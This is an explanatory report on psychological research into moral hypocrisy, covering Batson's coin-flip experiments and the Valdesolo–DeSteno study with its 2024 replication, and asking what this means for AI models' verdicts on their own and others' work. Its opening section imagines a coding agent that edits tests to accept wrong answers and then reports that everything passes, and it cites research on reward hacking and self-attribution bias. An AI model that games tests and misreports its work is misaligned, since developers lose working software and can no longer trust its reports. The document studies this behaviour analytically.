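# Moral hypocrisy: how people judge their own wrongdoing and the same act by others, and what this implies for AI models' verdicts

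## Two kinds of moral hypocrisy and the question they raise about AI models

Psychologists use the term "moral hypocrisy" for two findings. People often act against a moral standard that they endorse or claim to follow. They also often judge a wrong act more leniently when they did it themselves than when someone else did. Psychologists have studied both in the laboratory since the 1990s, mostly through small dilemmas, such as who gets a pleasant task and who gets a dull one, or whether to earn some money by causing a stranger discomfort. Both findings are now relevant to AI models, because the same model can do a piece of work and later judge work that its users attribute to another system.

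Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that reads, edits and runs software, to make a program pass its tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program gives the right answers. The agent cannot find the fault, so it edits the tests to accept the wrong answers and reports that everything passes. Some days later, someone shows the same AI model a record of this behaviour, says that it came from another agent, and asks for an assessment. The model replies that the other agent cheated.

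The story is invented, but the act in it is familiar. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists modifying or deleting tests among the known ways a model can earn its reward in training without doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also lists a milder case, in which an agent acknowledged a constraint against changing the tests but still wrote a new file into the directory that held them.

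A language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and returns a continuation of it. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply. A transcript is the written record of a run, including the user's instructions, the model's replies and commands, and the results that came back. An agent, in Gui's usage, is a language model together with the ordinary program that executes its commands and adds the results to the context. An earlier run is available to the model only if a person or program puts it into the context. So the model that condemns the test-editing in the story has no memory of having done the same thing, whereas a person in its place normally would.

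### The word–deed gap and the double standard

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes two kinds of moral hypocrisy. In the tradition of the social psychologist Daniel Batson, hypocrisy is a discrepancy between a judgment and a decision, in which someone judges an act wrong and does it anyway. This report calls it the word–deed gap, which is close to the "word–deed misalignment" of *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023). In the work of Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, hypocrisy is a discrepancy between two judgments, in which someone blames another person more than himself for doing the same thing. This report calls it the double standard.

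*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports the classic example of the word–deed gap. Sixteen of 20 undergraduates gave themselves the better of two tasks and left the dull one to somebody else, though only one of them later called that the moral thing to do. The term covers anyone who endorses a norm and then breaks it, whatever the reason. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* distinguishes people who only ever wanted to appear moral from people who meant to be moral but gave up once they saw what they would lose.

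Donations offer another way to measure the gap. In *Effects of the Presence and Behavior of In-Group and Out-Group Strangers*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2020) asked Chinese students how much of 50 yuan they would give to a cause, then a few minutes later gave them 20 real yuan and a chance to donate. With a stranger from another (artificially created) group beside them, students said they would give 69% on average but gave 32%. With a stranger from their own group, they said 65% and gave 59%, a difference that could easily be chance. The 69% is a forecast and may not reflect the students' moral standards, since people can overestimate their own generosity without believing they ought to be that generous.

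A person can show one kind of hypocrisy without the other. Someone who breaks a promise and then blames himself as much as he would blame a friend shows a word–deed gap but no double standard. Someone who thinks he may jump the queue when he is in a hurry, but resents hurried people who jump ahead of him, shows a double standard even though he follows the rule as he applies it to himself. Writers often confuse the two. Northeastern University (2007), for example, opened its announcement of Valdesolo and DeSteno's first experiment with the adage "Do as I say, not as I do", which describes a word–deed gap, and then defined the double standard that the two psychologists had measured.

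Researchers often sort hypocrisy into "interpersonal" and "intrapersonal" forms, but they disagree on which is which. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, call the double standard interpersonal and the word–deed gap intrapersonal. Bian and colleagues do the reverse. *Hypocrisy in ethical consumption* defines the intrapersonal kind as a difference between what people think they should do and what they think they would do, with no actual deed involved, and *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* defines the interpersonal kind as deceiving other people. The two terms are best avoided, because pooling the "interpersonal" results from these papers would mix lenient self-judgments with donations that fell short.

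### Measuring the self–other gap

An experiment on the double standard needs an actor, who did the act, and an observer, who only saw or read about it, and it needs both to rate the act. If the ratings express severity, so that a higher number means a worse act, then

self–other gap = (mean severity of judgment of the other's act) − (mean severity of judgment of one's own identical act)

If people rate another person's act 5 on a seven-point scale of wrongness and their own identical act 3, the gap is +2. A positive gap means they are more lenient toward themselves, and zero means they apply the same standard to both. A negative gap, known as hypercrisy, means they judge themselves more harshly than others.

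In many experiments, participants do not rate severity. In the one that *working to ignore our vice* (2008) describes, they rated how fairly someone had acted on a seven-point scale from "extremely fairly" to "extremely unfairly". Where higher numbers mean fairer, people who are lenient to themselves rate their own act higher, so the subtraction must be reversed to own act minus other's act. The same applies to the ratings that Sun and colleagues collected, where higher numbers meant more lenient judgments. On a scale from 1 to 7, one can instead convert fairness to severity by subtracting each rating from 8. A reader who makes neither adjustment will mistake leniency for harshness.

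The gap has a real limitation. It cannot show at which end the distortion lies. A gap of +2 could mean that people excuse themselves, or that they are unduly hard on others, or some of each. To tell these apart one needs a neutral baseline, a condition in which people judge the act with no author named. The gap then splits into two parts:

self–other gap = (severity for other − severity at baseline) + (severity at baseline − severity for self)

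If people rate an act's wrongness as 5 when someone else does it and 3 when they do it themselves, a baseline of 5 would mean that the whole gap comes from excusing themselves, and a baseline of 3 would mean that it all comes from harshness towards others. The same question arises for language models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that they took it.

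Experiments use different scales, so a half-point difference may be large in one and negligible in another. Researchers therefore usually also report an effect size. The most common is d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around their group's average. For example, Sun and colleagues asked some participants to memorise a hard string of characters, such as f594jn8, and others an easy one, such as 3333333, and then asked how much the task had interfered with reading a story. The hard-string group answered 2.900 on average and the easy-string group 2.140, a difference of 0.76. The standard deviations were 1.502 and 1.143, or about 1.33 combined, so d is 0.76 divided by 1.33, or 0.57. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the hard-string group reported more interference than about seven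 in ten of the easy-string group.

### Two groups or one person's two answers

A researcher can have one group judge their own act and another group judge the same act by someone else, or can ask each person for both judgments. In the experiment in *working to ignore our vice*, some participants assigned themselves an easy task and rated their own fairness, while others watched a confederate of the experimenter do the same and rated the confederate. Nobody gave both ratings, so participants could not notice an inconsistency between them and adjust their answers. However, a difference between the groups' averages does not show how many people have a double standard, because a few people who are very lenient toward themselves can raise the average as much as many who are slightly lenient.

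Sun and colleagues asked each participant to judge a transgression in which they were the wrongdoer and one by somebody else. This lets them measure the gap between the two judgments for every individual, but it may also lead people to guess the study's purpose and answer consistently to look good. To make that less likely, the researchers put an unrelated task between the two judgments and had half the participants judge themselves first and the other half judge the other person first.

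The choice of design also affects d, sometimes greatly. In the control group of the same experiment, participants rated their own transgressions 0.495 points more leniently than other people's. Sun and colleagues give a d of 0.487 for this, which implies that they divided by about one point, presumably the standard deviation of the ratings. But the gap between each person's two ratings varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.321, because people who rate generously tend to do so on both questions. Dividing by that number instead gives a d of about 1.5, so the same answers produce either a moderate or a very large effect. An effect size from paired answers therefore cannot be compared directly with one from separate groups unless both use the same denominator.

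### Real and imagined acts

Participants in the experiment by Sun and colleagues only imagined themselves as the wrongdoer in a scenario they read. Yu and colleagues observe that research on moral judgment relies mostly on such hypothetical cases, while research on moral decisions usually gives people choices with actual consequences. Showing a word–deed gap requires measuring what people do, or at least seriously trying to. Showing a double standard does not strictly require this, and much of the evidence for it comes from people judging acts they never committed.

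Judgments of imagined wrongdoing may not carry over to real wrongdoing. Someone who imagines having kept the money from a lost wallet has gained nothing and has nothing to defend, and he may well be answering a different question, about what sort of person he thinks he is. The donation experiment of Bian and colleagues gives some reason for caution, since in one of its two conditions students imagined acting more than twice as generously as they actually did.

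Studies of real acts have a selection problem, because experimenters cannot randomly assign people to do wrong. They can only offer the opportunity, so the actors who rate their own selfish choice are those who took it, while the observers include people who would have refused. This cannot have mattered much in the experiment that *working to ignore our vice* recounts, where 93% of those with the choice gave themselves the easy task, but it matters more when a sizeable minority behaves well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes a replication team that excluded the "altruists" who had willingly taken the harder task. That was sensible, but the team could not exclude the equivalent people among the observers, who never had to choose. Some of any remaining gap could therefore reflect a difference between the people judging rather than a difference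 in how one person judges himself and others.

### What a harsher verdict could show

*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025) discusses the human experiment that comes closest to the story of the edited tests. Sixty-one participants made a series of choices between a harmful option, which earned them more money but gave a stranger more electric shocks, and an option with less money and fewer shocks. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it was for someone else to choose the harmful option, without knowing that these were the same choices they had faced. For each choice, the researchers multiplied the blame a participant assigned by the probability that the participant would have chosen the harmful option, then added up the products. By this measure, 97% of participants were hypocrites to some degree.

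That percentage sounds more damning than it is, because the sum rises above zero as soon as a participant has some probability of doing harm and assigns some blame for it. More importantly, the participants never rated their own choices. The experiment therefore shows a gap between word and deed, taking participants' verdicts on another person as their standard. It doesn't show whether they held a double standard, since a participant with a high score might have condemned himself just as severely if asked.

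The experiment is valuable because it also measured the conflict and guilt that participants felt while making their choices. An earlier analysis of the same data found that people who blamed more hypocritically felt more of both. This is evidence of norm recognition, which means that an agent registers, when it acts, that the act is unwanted or wrong. The evidence comes from what participants felt during the decision, not from the blame they assigned a week later.

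In the story of the edited tests, the model condemns the edits only afterwards. Its judgment of the transcript is a third-party verdict, a judgment of conduct that the prompt presents as another agent's. This verdict alone doesn't show that the model knew it was cheating when it edited the tests. Someone might infer that it did, because it can now recognise the edits as cheating. The inference might seem stronger if the model also judges its own edits more mildly than the other agent's, since the leniency looks like an excuse and people seldom excuse what they don't recognise as wrong.

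But a harsher verdict on another's act could arise without any of that. A request for an assessment may lead the model to apply a standard it didn't use while editing. The judge may lack information that the actor had, such as how ambiguous the instructions were. Or the rating may depend on where the act appears in the context and whom the text names as its author, regardless of what the model registered when it acted. For both people and models, the question is which of these explains a given gap, and whether a verdict on someone else can ever establish what the actor knew.

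## Batson's experiments on appearing fair while choosing selfishly

Batson and his colleagues at the University of Kansas devised a procedure in which people can treat a stranger slightly unfairly without the stranger finding out. It measures the gap between what people say is right and what they do. It also gives more direct evidence than most research of whether people recognise a norm as they break it, because in most versions participants read which option others consider fair shortly before they choose.

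### A private choice between two tasks

*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell each participant that they are studying how rewards affect performance. One task earns a raffle ticket that could win $30, and the other is boring and earns nothing. They add that, for a second purpose, this participant will decide which task she does and which goes to another person, who will never meet her or learn that anyone made a choice. They then leave her alone to decide. In fact there is no other person, and every participant gets to assign the tasks.

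Afterwards she rates her own conduct. *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (Defever, 2016), a master's thesis that reused Batson's materials, gives the wording as "Do you think the way you made the task assignment was morally right?" She answers on a scale from 1 ("Not at all") to 9 ("Yes, totally"). She also answers an open question about what the most moral way to assign the tasks would have been.

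In the first of their 1997 studies, where 16 of 20 women took the good task and only one later called that moral, Batson et al. said nothing about morality before the choice. According to Sie, those who took the good task rated their choice at 4.4 on average, and those who gave it away rated theirs at 8.4. Since 4.4 is just below the middle of the scale, the women who took the good task were hardly condemning themselves. And because nobody had raised morality beforehand, their answers can't show whether they thought about fairness while choosing.

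In the second study, before assigning the tasks, participants read in the instructions that people in an earlier run had thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance at the good task. The experimenters also supplied a coin that participants could flip if they wished. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten assigned themselves the good task.

A fair coin seldom treats people so well. Ten flips can fall in 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely ways. Exactly one of these gives ten wins, and ten of them give nine wins, one for each flip that could be the single loss. So if everyone had obeyed the coin, the probability of nine or more wins would be

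(10 + 1) / 1,024 = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

Some of the flippers almost certainly ignored the result, or flipped again until they liked it, but it is impossible to know which ones. On average five of the ten would win honestly, which would mean that about four of the five losers cheated, but six or seven may well have won honestly. Sie reports that 90% of the participants who did not flip the coin also took the good task, so those who flipped were no more likely to give it away.

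A third study replaced the coin with the experimenter's assignment, which participants could accept or reject. They were significantly more likely to accept it when it gave them the good task.

Flipping the coin did affect how participants saw themselves. Sie reports that those who took the good task after flipping rated the morality of their choice at 7.11 on average, while those who took it without flipping rated theirs at 3.56. This difference is large, given that both groups did almost the same thing to the other person. But participants rated only themselves, so these ratings cannot show a double standard.

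### Two ways to deceive oneself

In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways someone could cheat on a coin flip and still feel moral. The person might misperceive what they did, or might see it accurately but avoid comparing it with their standards.

Someone who flips an ordinary coin without first deciding what heads means can easily misperceive the result, concluding when heads comes up that heads gave her the good task. So in the first of the 1999 studies, Batson and his colleagues labelled the coin so that one side gave the good task to the participant and the other gave it to the other person. Those who flipped still did not produce a fair result, because some of them saw the label giving the good task to the other person and took it themselves. This is the best evidence in the series that the cheats knew what the fair procedure required when they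 departed from it.

The second study tested whether people avoid comparing their behaviour with their standards. The researchers had participants choose in front of a mirror, on the theory that seeing themselves would prompt this comparison. With the mirror, those who flipped the coin took the good task half the time, as expected from a fair coin. Sie adds that among those who didn't flip, the share who took the good task fell to 62%.

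In the third study the experimenters used the mirror again but did not draw attention to the moral standard beforehand. This time self-awareness led people to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally. Sie reports that four participants in this condition said the most moral way to assign the tasks was to give oneself the good task, three favoured a random method, three favoured giving the good task to the other person, and five said there was no morally right way. In the first 1997 study, only one woman in 20 had called it moral to take the good task herself.

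If these results are right, the people who cheated in the ordinary version knew the standard but did not apply it to themselves until something made them do so. A participant who flipped the coin would know that it came up against her and that people regard the coin as fair, but she would not connect the two facts.

The mirror result is fragile. It rests on ten people who flipped the coin in front of a mirror, out of 23 who flipped at all. Defever, who had 161 participants in his analysis, tested the idea with one large mirror, with twelve more mirrors around the participant as well as the large one, and with all the mirrors turned away. He suspected that seeing their own faces makes people feel watched, so more mirrors should have made them more honest, but they didn't. Of the 81 people who flipped, 57 took the good task, and the share was 68% with no mirror, 73% with one and 70% with the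 full array.

If about 70% of people who flip the coin give themselves the better task, with or without a mirror, a group of ten would include five or fewer who did so about 15% of the time, so chance could easily have produced the original result. Defever's work is a single thesis, and he always told participants beforehand that most people think an even-handed method is fairest, so he did not test the version in which standards shifted to fit behaviour. But he did test whether a mirror makes people obey the coin, with a sample several times larger than the original, and found that it did not.

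The basic finding, that coin flippers get the good task more often than chance would predict, held up much better. In Defever's study, 57 of the 81 flippers ended up with the good task. If all of them had obeyed a fair coin, a result at least that high would occur about once in six thousand tries. His rate of about 70% is still well below the 85–90% he gives for Batson's studies. The cheating is real, but 90% is probably too high an estimate of how many flippers end up with the good task.

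### Do cheats feel more moral than people who simply take?

Flippers who took the good task could have rated themselves higher on average because some of them won it fairly and had good reason to rate themselves highly. Suppose that of nine such people, five won fairly and rated themselves 9, while four cheated and rated themselves 3.56, the same as people who didn't flip the coin. The average would be 6.6, most of the way from 3.56 to the reported 7.11, even if no cheat felt better for having flipped.

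Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested this explanation and found no support for it. To separate the honest winners from the cheats, an observer secretly watched the participants. Sie explains that the observer could see the coin's coloured labels through a tiny opening in the paper covering a small window. The participants who flipped and cheated rated themselves 5.56 on average, compared with 3.89 for those who took the good task without flipping. On these figures, the cheats gave themselves some moral credit for flipping the coin.

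Defever could make the same comparison because he filmed his participants and coded the results of their flips. People who won the flip and took the good task rated themselves 7.71. The 16 who lost and took it anyway rated themselves 5.06, and the 63 who took it without flipping rated themselves 4.32. The cheats again rated themselves higher than the people who simply took the task, but the 0.74-point difference could easily be due to chance in groups of these sizes. Honest winners clearly rated themselves far above both other groups. It seems that flippers' higher moral self-ratings come mostly from people who did nothing wrong, and that the extra credit cheats give themselves is small or uncertain.

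The 2002 paper also examined two other alternatives. The first study found no support for the idea that people falsify the flip because they aren't thinking enough about social standards of fairness. The second study examined why self-reported personal moral responsibility had failed to predict who acted morally. People who honestly won the flip might have hidden a connection, since they took the good task without being selfish, but the study found no support for this idea either.

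In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) reviewed his group's attempts to strengthen people's motivation to be moral and reported that imagining oneself in the other's place, as the Golden Rule recommends, had limited effects. Someone who does this may conclude only that he too would dislike the dull task, which he knew already. If the cheats had simply forgotten the other person, the instruction should have helped a good deal, so its limited effect suggests that most people who took the good task already knew what was at stake for the other person. Sie writes more favourably of a different instruction, to imagine how the other person would feel on receiving the dull task, and treats it as a way of arousing altruism.

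### Did the cheats plan to cheat?

Batson concluded that many people are motivated to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires, and that to reach this goal fully they must deceive themselves. The claim about self-deception is the most disputed. A person can flip a coin to look good to other people, which psychologists call impression management, without deceiving himself about what he is doing.

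Lönnqvist and colleagues argued in *Moral hypocrisy* (2014) that this is what happens. In three studies with 256 participants, they moved Batson's design into the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides money between himself and another who has no say. According to a seminar abstract published before the paper by CREED (2013), an experimental economics group in Amsterdam, 26 of 64 dictators chose to let a coin decide, and all 26 reported an outcome in their own favour. If the flips were fair and honestly reported, the chance of this would be about 1 in 67 million.

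The main evidence comes from the third study, in which Lönnqvist and his colleagues offered 32 dictators a coin whose result they could not rig. Only four (13%) chose it, compared with 41% when cheating was possible. Someone who sincerely believes he is letting the coin decide should be about as willing to use a coin he can't rig as one he can, so the researchers inferred that hypocrites do not deceive themselves. They also found that hypocrisy correlated with valuing conformity, which they took as a sign of wanting to look moral to others.

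The inference is reasonable but goes slightly beyond the evidence. The two groups of dictators were different people, so nobody observed the same person accept the loose coin and refuse the binding one. Someone may also prefer being able to ignore the result without planning to do so, for example if he flips the loose coin hoping to win and doesn't think about what he will do if he loses. The correlation with conformity is even weaker evidence, since people who care about meeting expectations may also want to look good to themselves.

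An earlier conference version of the paper, *Moral hypocrisy* (Walkowitz, Lönnqvist and Irlenbusch, 2013), included a fourth study in which hypocrisy fell once people learned how common it was in that situation. This fits impression management, because a coin flip no longer impresses an audience that knows how often people cheat with it. It also fits Batson's account, because hearing about other people's cheating may prompt people to examine their own.

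Lin and Miller (2021), in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*, proposed instead that people revise their preferences as their options change. On this view, most people who flip the coin do so sincerely. They hope to win the better task by luck so they can have it without reproaching themselves, and they look for a justification only after they lose.

INSEAD Knowledge's *We All Want to Be Good*, an article by one of the two researchers, describes their four studies. In the first, participants rated how happy they would be with different outcomes on a seven-point scale. Winning the better task by a coin toss scored highest (5.91), above simply assigning it to oneself (5.24), and losing it by a toss scored lowest (3.58). A person who expects to win therefore has a selfish reason to flip the coin honestly.

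In the second study, 495 of 804 people (62%) chose to let a randomiser decide who got a task with a possible $10 bonus. The researchers had told them that the result would be final, so they could not have been planning to cheat. The third study found that participants thought it more justifiable to ignore a coin flip when it had been optional than when it had been mandatory. People who lose an optional flip can excuse ignoring it by saying that they could have just taken the good task in the first place.

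The fourth study let people either click on a randomiser or skip it and assign themselves the better task, and 54% clicked on the randomiser. Most of those who lost went on to the assignment stage, where about half honestly gave the better task to the other person and half took it themselves. Some of the other losers went back, un-clicked the randomiser as though they had never seen its result, and took the better task. Winners were much less likely to un-click, so careless clicking cannot explain why losers did so.

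These proportions fit the coin experiments fairly well. If half of all flippers win and half of the losers cheat, three quarters will end up with the good task, which is close to Defever's 70% and somewhat below Batson's nine in ten. Defever's data also confirm that many losers were honest. Of his 81 flippers, 41 won and took the good task, so at most 40 lost. Sixteen of the losers cheated, which is at least 40% of them, and up to 24 accepted the dull task after losing.

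Lin and Miller found that 62% of participants were willing to accept a binding randomiser, whereas Lönnqvist and his colleagues found that 13% were. These results support opposite conclusions about what people intend when they flip a coin. The stakes may account for part of the difference, because Lönnqvist's participants were dividing money directly, while Lin and Miller's were assigning a task that offered only a chance of a bonus. Lin and Miller had also reminded people that a coin toss is considered fairest.

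One of Batson's experiments, which Sie recounts, suggests that how much people stand to lose does affect whether they act fairly. Participants could flip the coin themselves or let the experimenter flip it. Of those who chose to use the coin, 80% left it to the experimenter, giving up their chance to cheat. When the experimenters announced that poor performance on the dull task would bring uncomfortable electric shocks, that share fell to 25%, and half of the participants took the good task without using the coin. Batson called this pattern overpowered integrity, meaning that people intend to be fair until they notice what they could lose.

 

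The rival accounts differ over when the cheat knows that he is being unfair. If he is managing impressions, he knows before he flips. On Lin and Miller's account, he means to be fair when he flips and cheats only once he has lost and has an excuse ready. On Batson's account, he knows the result and the standard but avoids comparing them. On all three accounts, a loser with a labelled coin has seen who should get the task. The people who un-clicked the randomiser are hard to explain otherwise, because people have little reason to undo a result that they don't think counts against them.

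### Was the equal chance a duty?

Sie accepts most of the findings but doubts that the participants did anything wrong. She rejects Batson's assumptions that acting morally means acting on a principle one has affirmed, and that people can easily say which principle applies. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to help someone pick up spilled groceries and both see an expensive bracelet within reach. It would be awkward for either to grab it, and tossing a coin seems natural. But if one of them arrives first and sees the bracelet, that person has no duty to share the luck.

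The participant in Batson's experiment resembles the person who arrived first. The other person is absent and will never know that there was a choice. The main reason to think both have an equal claim is that the experimenters bring up fairness. So, Sie argues, participants may have been mistaken in thinking that the equal-chance principle applied, or they may have named it as the admirable thing to do rather than as something they owed. Batson interpreted the third mirror study as showing that people adjusted their standards to suit their behaviour, but Sie suggests that self-awareness may have given them a more honest view of the standard they held.

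Sie therefore takes the experiments to show how much people care about morality. Merely presenting a principle as moral leads some people to follow it at their own expense, and leads others to deceive themselves about whether they did. This explains why someone alone in a room would bother to flip a coin he could ignore, which a purely cynical account has trouble explaining. Concern for appearances explains only some of it. Sie reports that 80% of participants used the coin when they expected the other person to learn how the tasks had been assigned, but half still used it when that person would never know. The division of tasks was the same in both versions.

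Her argument weakens the claim that the cheats acted wrongly by their own standards more than it weakens the claim that they knew which course was fair. In Defever's experiment, 13 of the 16 people who lost the flip and took the good task anyway said that the most moral way to assign the tasks was to flip the coin or to give the other person the good task. The remaining three said that the decision was not morally relevant, which is roughly Sie's view. But before choosing, the 13 had read that most people consider an even-handed method fairest. Some of them may have been repeating the instructions, and because they answered after choosing, we can't tell them apart from people who believed it all along.

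## Valdesolo and DeSteno's experiment on judging oneself and others, and its replication

Batson's participants rated only themselves. In 2007 Valdesolo and DeSteno kept his private choice between a pleasant task and a dull one, but also had other participants watch someone make the selfish choice and rate how fairly he had acted. Their study, published in *Psychological Science*, became the best-known experiment on the double standard.

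### Four groups and one selfish choice

Jones (2011) describes the two tasks in an essay on hypocrisy. The easy one, a short survey and a photo hunt, took ten minutes. The other took 45 minutes and consisted of logic puzzles followed by a long mental rotation exercise, in which people work out what an object would look like if it were turned. The experimenters explained the unusual arrangement as a test of a new type of experimental design.

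Participants could assign the tasks themselves or let a randomiser decide, with the remaining task supposedly going to another person. According to Moral Psychology Resources (2012), a blog, the choice was anonymous and the other person did not exist, as in Batson's procedure. All but two of the people who had the choice took the easy task. Northeastern University reported that about 88% acted selfishly, meaning that they gave themselves the easy task without using the randomiser.

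Valdesolo and DeSteno's selfish participants had all simply taken the better task, so their self-ratings avoid the mixture of honest coin-flip winners and cheats that complicated Batson's.

The remaining participants made no choice. They watched a confederate of the experimenters take the easy task, and then rated him. One group knew nothing about him. Participants in the other two groups had first estimated how often various events occur, and the experimenters had then given each person a meaningless label, "overestimator" or "underestimator". One of these groups learned that the confederate shared their label, and the other that he had the opposite one. Psychologists call groups formed this way minimal groups, because the members have only a newly assigned label in common.

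That makes four conditions: oneself, an unaffiliated stranger, a member of one's own group (the in-group) and a member of the other group (the out-group). The experiment had 76 participants, or 19 per condition if the researchers divided them evenly.

Jones writes as though the people who made the choice also watched the confederate afterward. Northeastern and Moral Psychology Resources both describe separate groups, which is probably right, since each participant in the later replication also judged either his own choice or someone else's. The difference matters because the selection problem arises only with separate groups.

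### A gap of about one point

Jones reports that, on a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant fairer, participants who acted selfishly rated their own choice about 4, while observers rated the same choice by an unaffiliated stranger about 3 (both figures are rounded). Since 4 is the middle of the scale, the selfish participants rated their own choice as neither fair nor unfair, while the observers rated the stranger's as unfair.

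The group labels also affected participants' judgments. Northeastern reported that participants judged a selfish member of their own group no more harshly than themselves, while Jones says they judged the in-group member more leniently than themselves. Both accounts could be right if the difference was small. Jones adds that participants judged the out-group member more harshly than the stranger.

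The condition with the unaffiliated stranger provides the comparison for people's judgments of themselves and a baseline for the two groups. People who rate the in-group member above the stranger are favouring their own group, and people who rate the out-group member below the stranger are penalising outsiders, which is called out-group derogation. According to Jones, people did both. The self–other gap had no neutral baseline, so its one point cannot be divided into favouring oneself and penalising the stranger.

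If participants judged an in-group confederate as mildly as themselves, neither guilt nor private knowledge of one's own reasons can fully explain the double standard. A participant had no guilt to soothe over the confederate's choice, and he learned nothing about the confederate's reasons from hearing that they were both overestimators. DeSteno said that distrust between groups comes partly from "a more fundamental bias of the mind", but a few dozen people and a made-up label are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

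### What 19 people per group can show

Suppose that a researcher compares two groups of n people and accepts a difference as real when it passes the usual 5% test. The smallest true effect that she can expect to detect four times in five is approximately

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% success rate. The square root is how far, in standard deviations, the difference between two group averages typically differs from its true value by chance. With 19 people per group it is 0.324, which makes d about 0.91. An effect that large means that the average person in one group gives a higher rating than about eight in ten people in the other.

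An experiment of this size usually misses smaller effects. If the true gap were about as large as the d of 0.49 that Sun and colleagues found for imagined transgressions, an experiment with 19 people per group would detect it only about one time in three. Any significant result would also overstate the gap, because a difference between groups of this size passes the 5% test only if the observed d is at least about 0.65, which is 30% above a true effect of 0.5.

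The group that judged itself probably had fewer than 19 people. According to Moral Psychology Resources, all but two choosers took the easy task, and the university put the share of selfish choices at about 88%. That matches 15 of 17 choosers, whereas 17 of 19 would be about 89.5%. If there were 17 choosers, only 15 had a selfish act of their own to rate. Comparing 15 people with 19 raises the smallest reliably detectable d to nearly 1.

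The reported one-point gap is therefore a loose estimate. With 19 people on each side, it is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of the ratings was below about 1.5 points. If the standard deviation was 1.3, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.1 points, which is trivial, to 1.9 points, which is nearly a third of the scale. Chance alone would then typically shift the difference between any two conditions by about 0.4 points, so the order in which Jones places the in-group member and oneself means little.

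None of this makes the 2007 result false. Valdesolo and DeSteno found a gap again in their 2008 memory-load study. But a second result from the same laboratory is weaker support than one from independent researchers, and 17 years passed before a much larger test appeared.

### The replication with 1,216 people

Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) published that test as *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*. Preregistration means researchers file their hypotheses and methods before they collect the data, so they cannot later pick whichever comparison happens to work. The team ran two experiments with Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One, with 610 people, used minimal groups and aimed to repeat the original directly. The other, with 606 people, replaced the meaningless labels with political parties.

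If the 610 people were divided evenly among four conditions, each condition had about 150. The formula then gives a smallest reliably detectable d of about 0.32, roughly a third of what the original could detect. An effect strong enough to pass the 5% test in 2007 would almost certainly have shown up again, provided the original estimate was accurate and the new experiment was similar enough.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, moving the replication online required changes to the experiment. Participants estimated the number of dots on a screen and then received their labels. The researchers put them into four-person chat rooms that included both overestimators and underestimators, where they discussed how they felt about belonging to their group. Participants also completed a short survey on how much they valued their membership. The easy task was now an eight-minute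 search for differences between two pictures, and the other task was 20 minutes of difficult logic problems.

A selfish participant therefore saved 12 minutes in 2024, compared with 35 in 2007. A smaller wrong gives observers less to condemn and the actor less to excuse, so a smaller gap between their judgments would be unsurprising. The effect of the chat rooms is harder to guess. Talking about a label may make it feel more real, but talking to people with the other label may show participants that those people are much like them.

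The original pattern did not reappear with minimal groups. After the researchers excluded the "altruists" who took the harder task, participants generally rated the task assignment as equally fair whether they, an in-group member or an out-group member had made it. Only those who identified strongly with their new group favoured its members.

That exception deserves some caution and a replication of its own, because the effect appears only in a subgroup and the overall comparison shows nothing. People took the survey before the task assignment, so they could not have reported strong identification to justify their ratings. But the experimenters did not assign them to identify strongly, and people who quickly become attached to the label "overestimator" may differ from others in many ways, including how readily they go along with what an experimenter seems to want.

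The difference was clearer with political groups than with minimal groups. Participants, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, rated the choices of people from the other party as less fair than those of people from their own, although the choice had nothing to do with politics. The strength of a participant's party affiliation did not significantly change the difference. Robertson and colleagues interpret the political result as out-group derogation, which they suggest is typical of groups competing for something only one can have, such as electoral power. They interpret the minimal-group result as in-group favouritism.

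When the researchers combined both experiments, participants rated in-group members as fairer than out-group members. This does not establish the claim about trivial labels, because the combined effect could come entirely from the political experiment. If the out-group member's rating fell by half a standard deviation in that experiment and not at all in the other, the combined data would show a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which a test with some 300 people per condition would usually detect.

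There is also evidence that people go easier on members of their own group when that group exists outside the laboratory. *Group membership and adolescents’ third-party punishment* describes about 300 adolescents who judged an unfair division made by a classmate or by a stranger. They saw the classmate's division as less unfair, felt less angry about it and punished it less severely, with reported effect sizes equivalent to a d of at least 0.5 on each measure. But pupils know their classmates and will meet them again, so the leniency may come from prudence or familiarity as much as from group loyalty.

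FORRT, an organisation that keeps an online atlas of replications, lists the 2024 study as the only replication of the 2007 experiment and records the outcome as "failed". That is a fair summary for minimal groups, but in-group leniency did appear between political parties and in the pooled data.

### Did people judge themselves more leniently?

Robertson and colleagues frame their study around groups, and their abstract reports mixed evidence of "intergroup moral hypocrisy". The important comparison for the double standard is between participants' ratings of themselves and of others. The Association reports this comparison for one pairing, and the result does not support the double standard. Participants in minimal groups rated out-group members as no less fair than themselves.

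According to Jones, participants in 2007 rated the out-group member lowest, below the unaffiliated stranger. So the gap between oneself and an out-group member should have been the easiest to find. If that gap vanished, the gap between oneself and an unaffiliated stranger probably did too. Neither the abstract nor the Association reports that comparison or how participants in the political experiment rated themselves.

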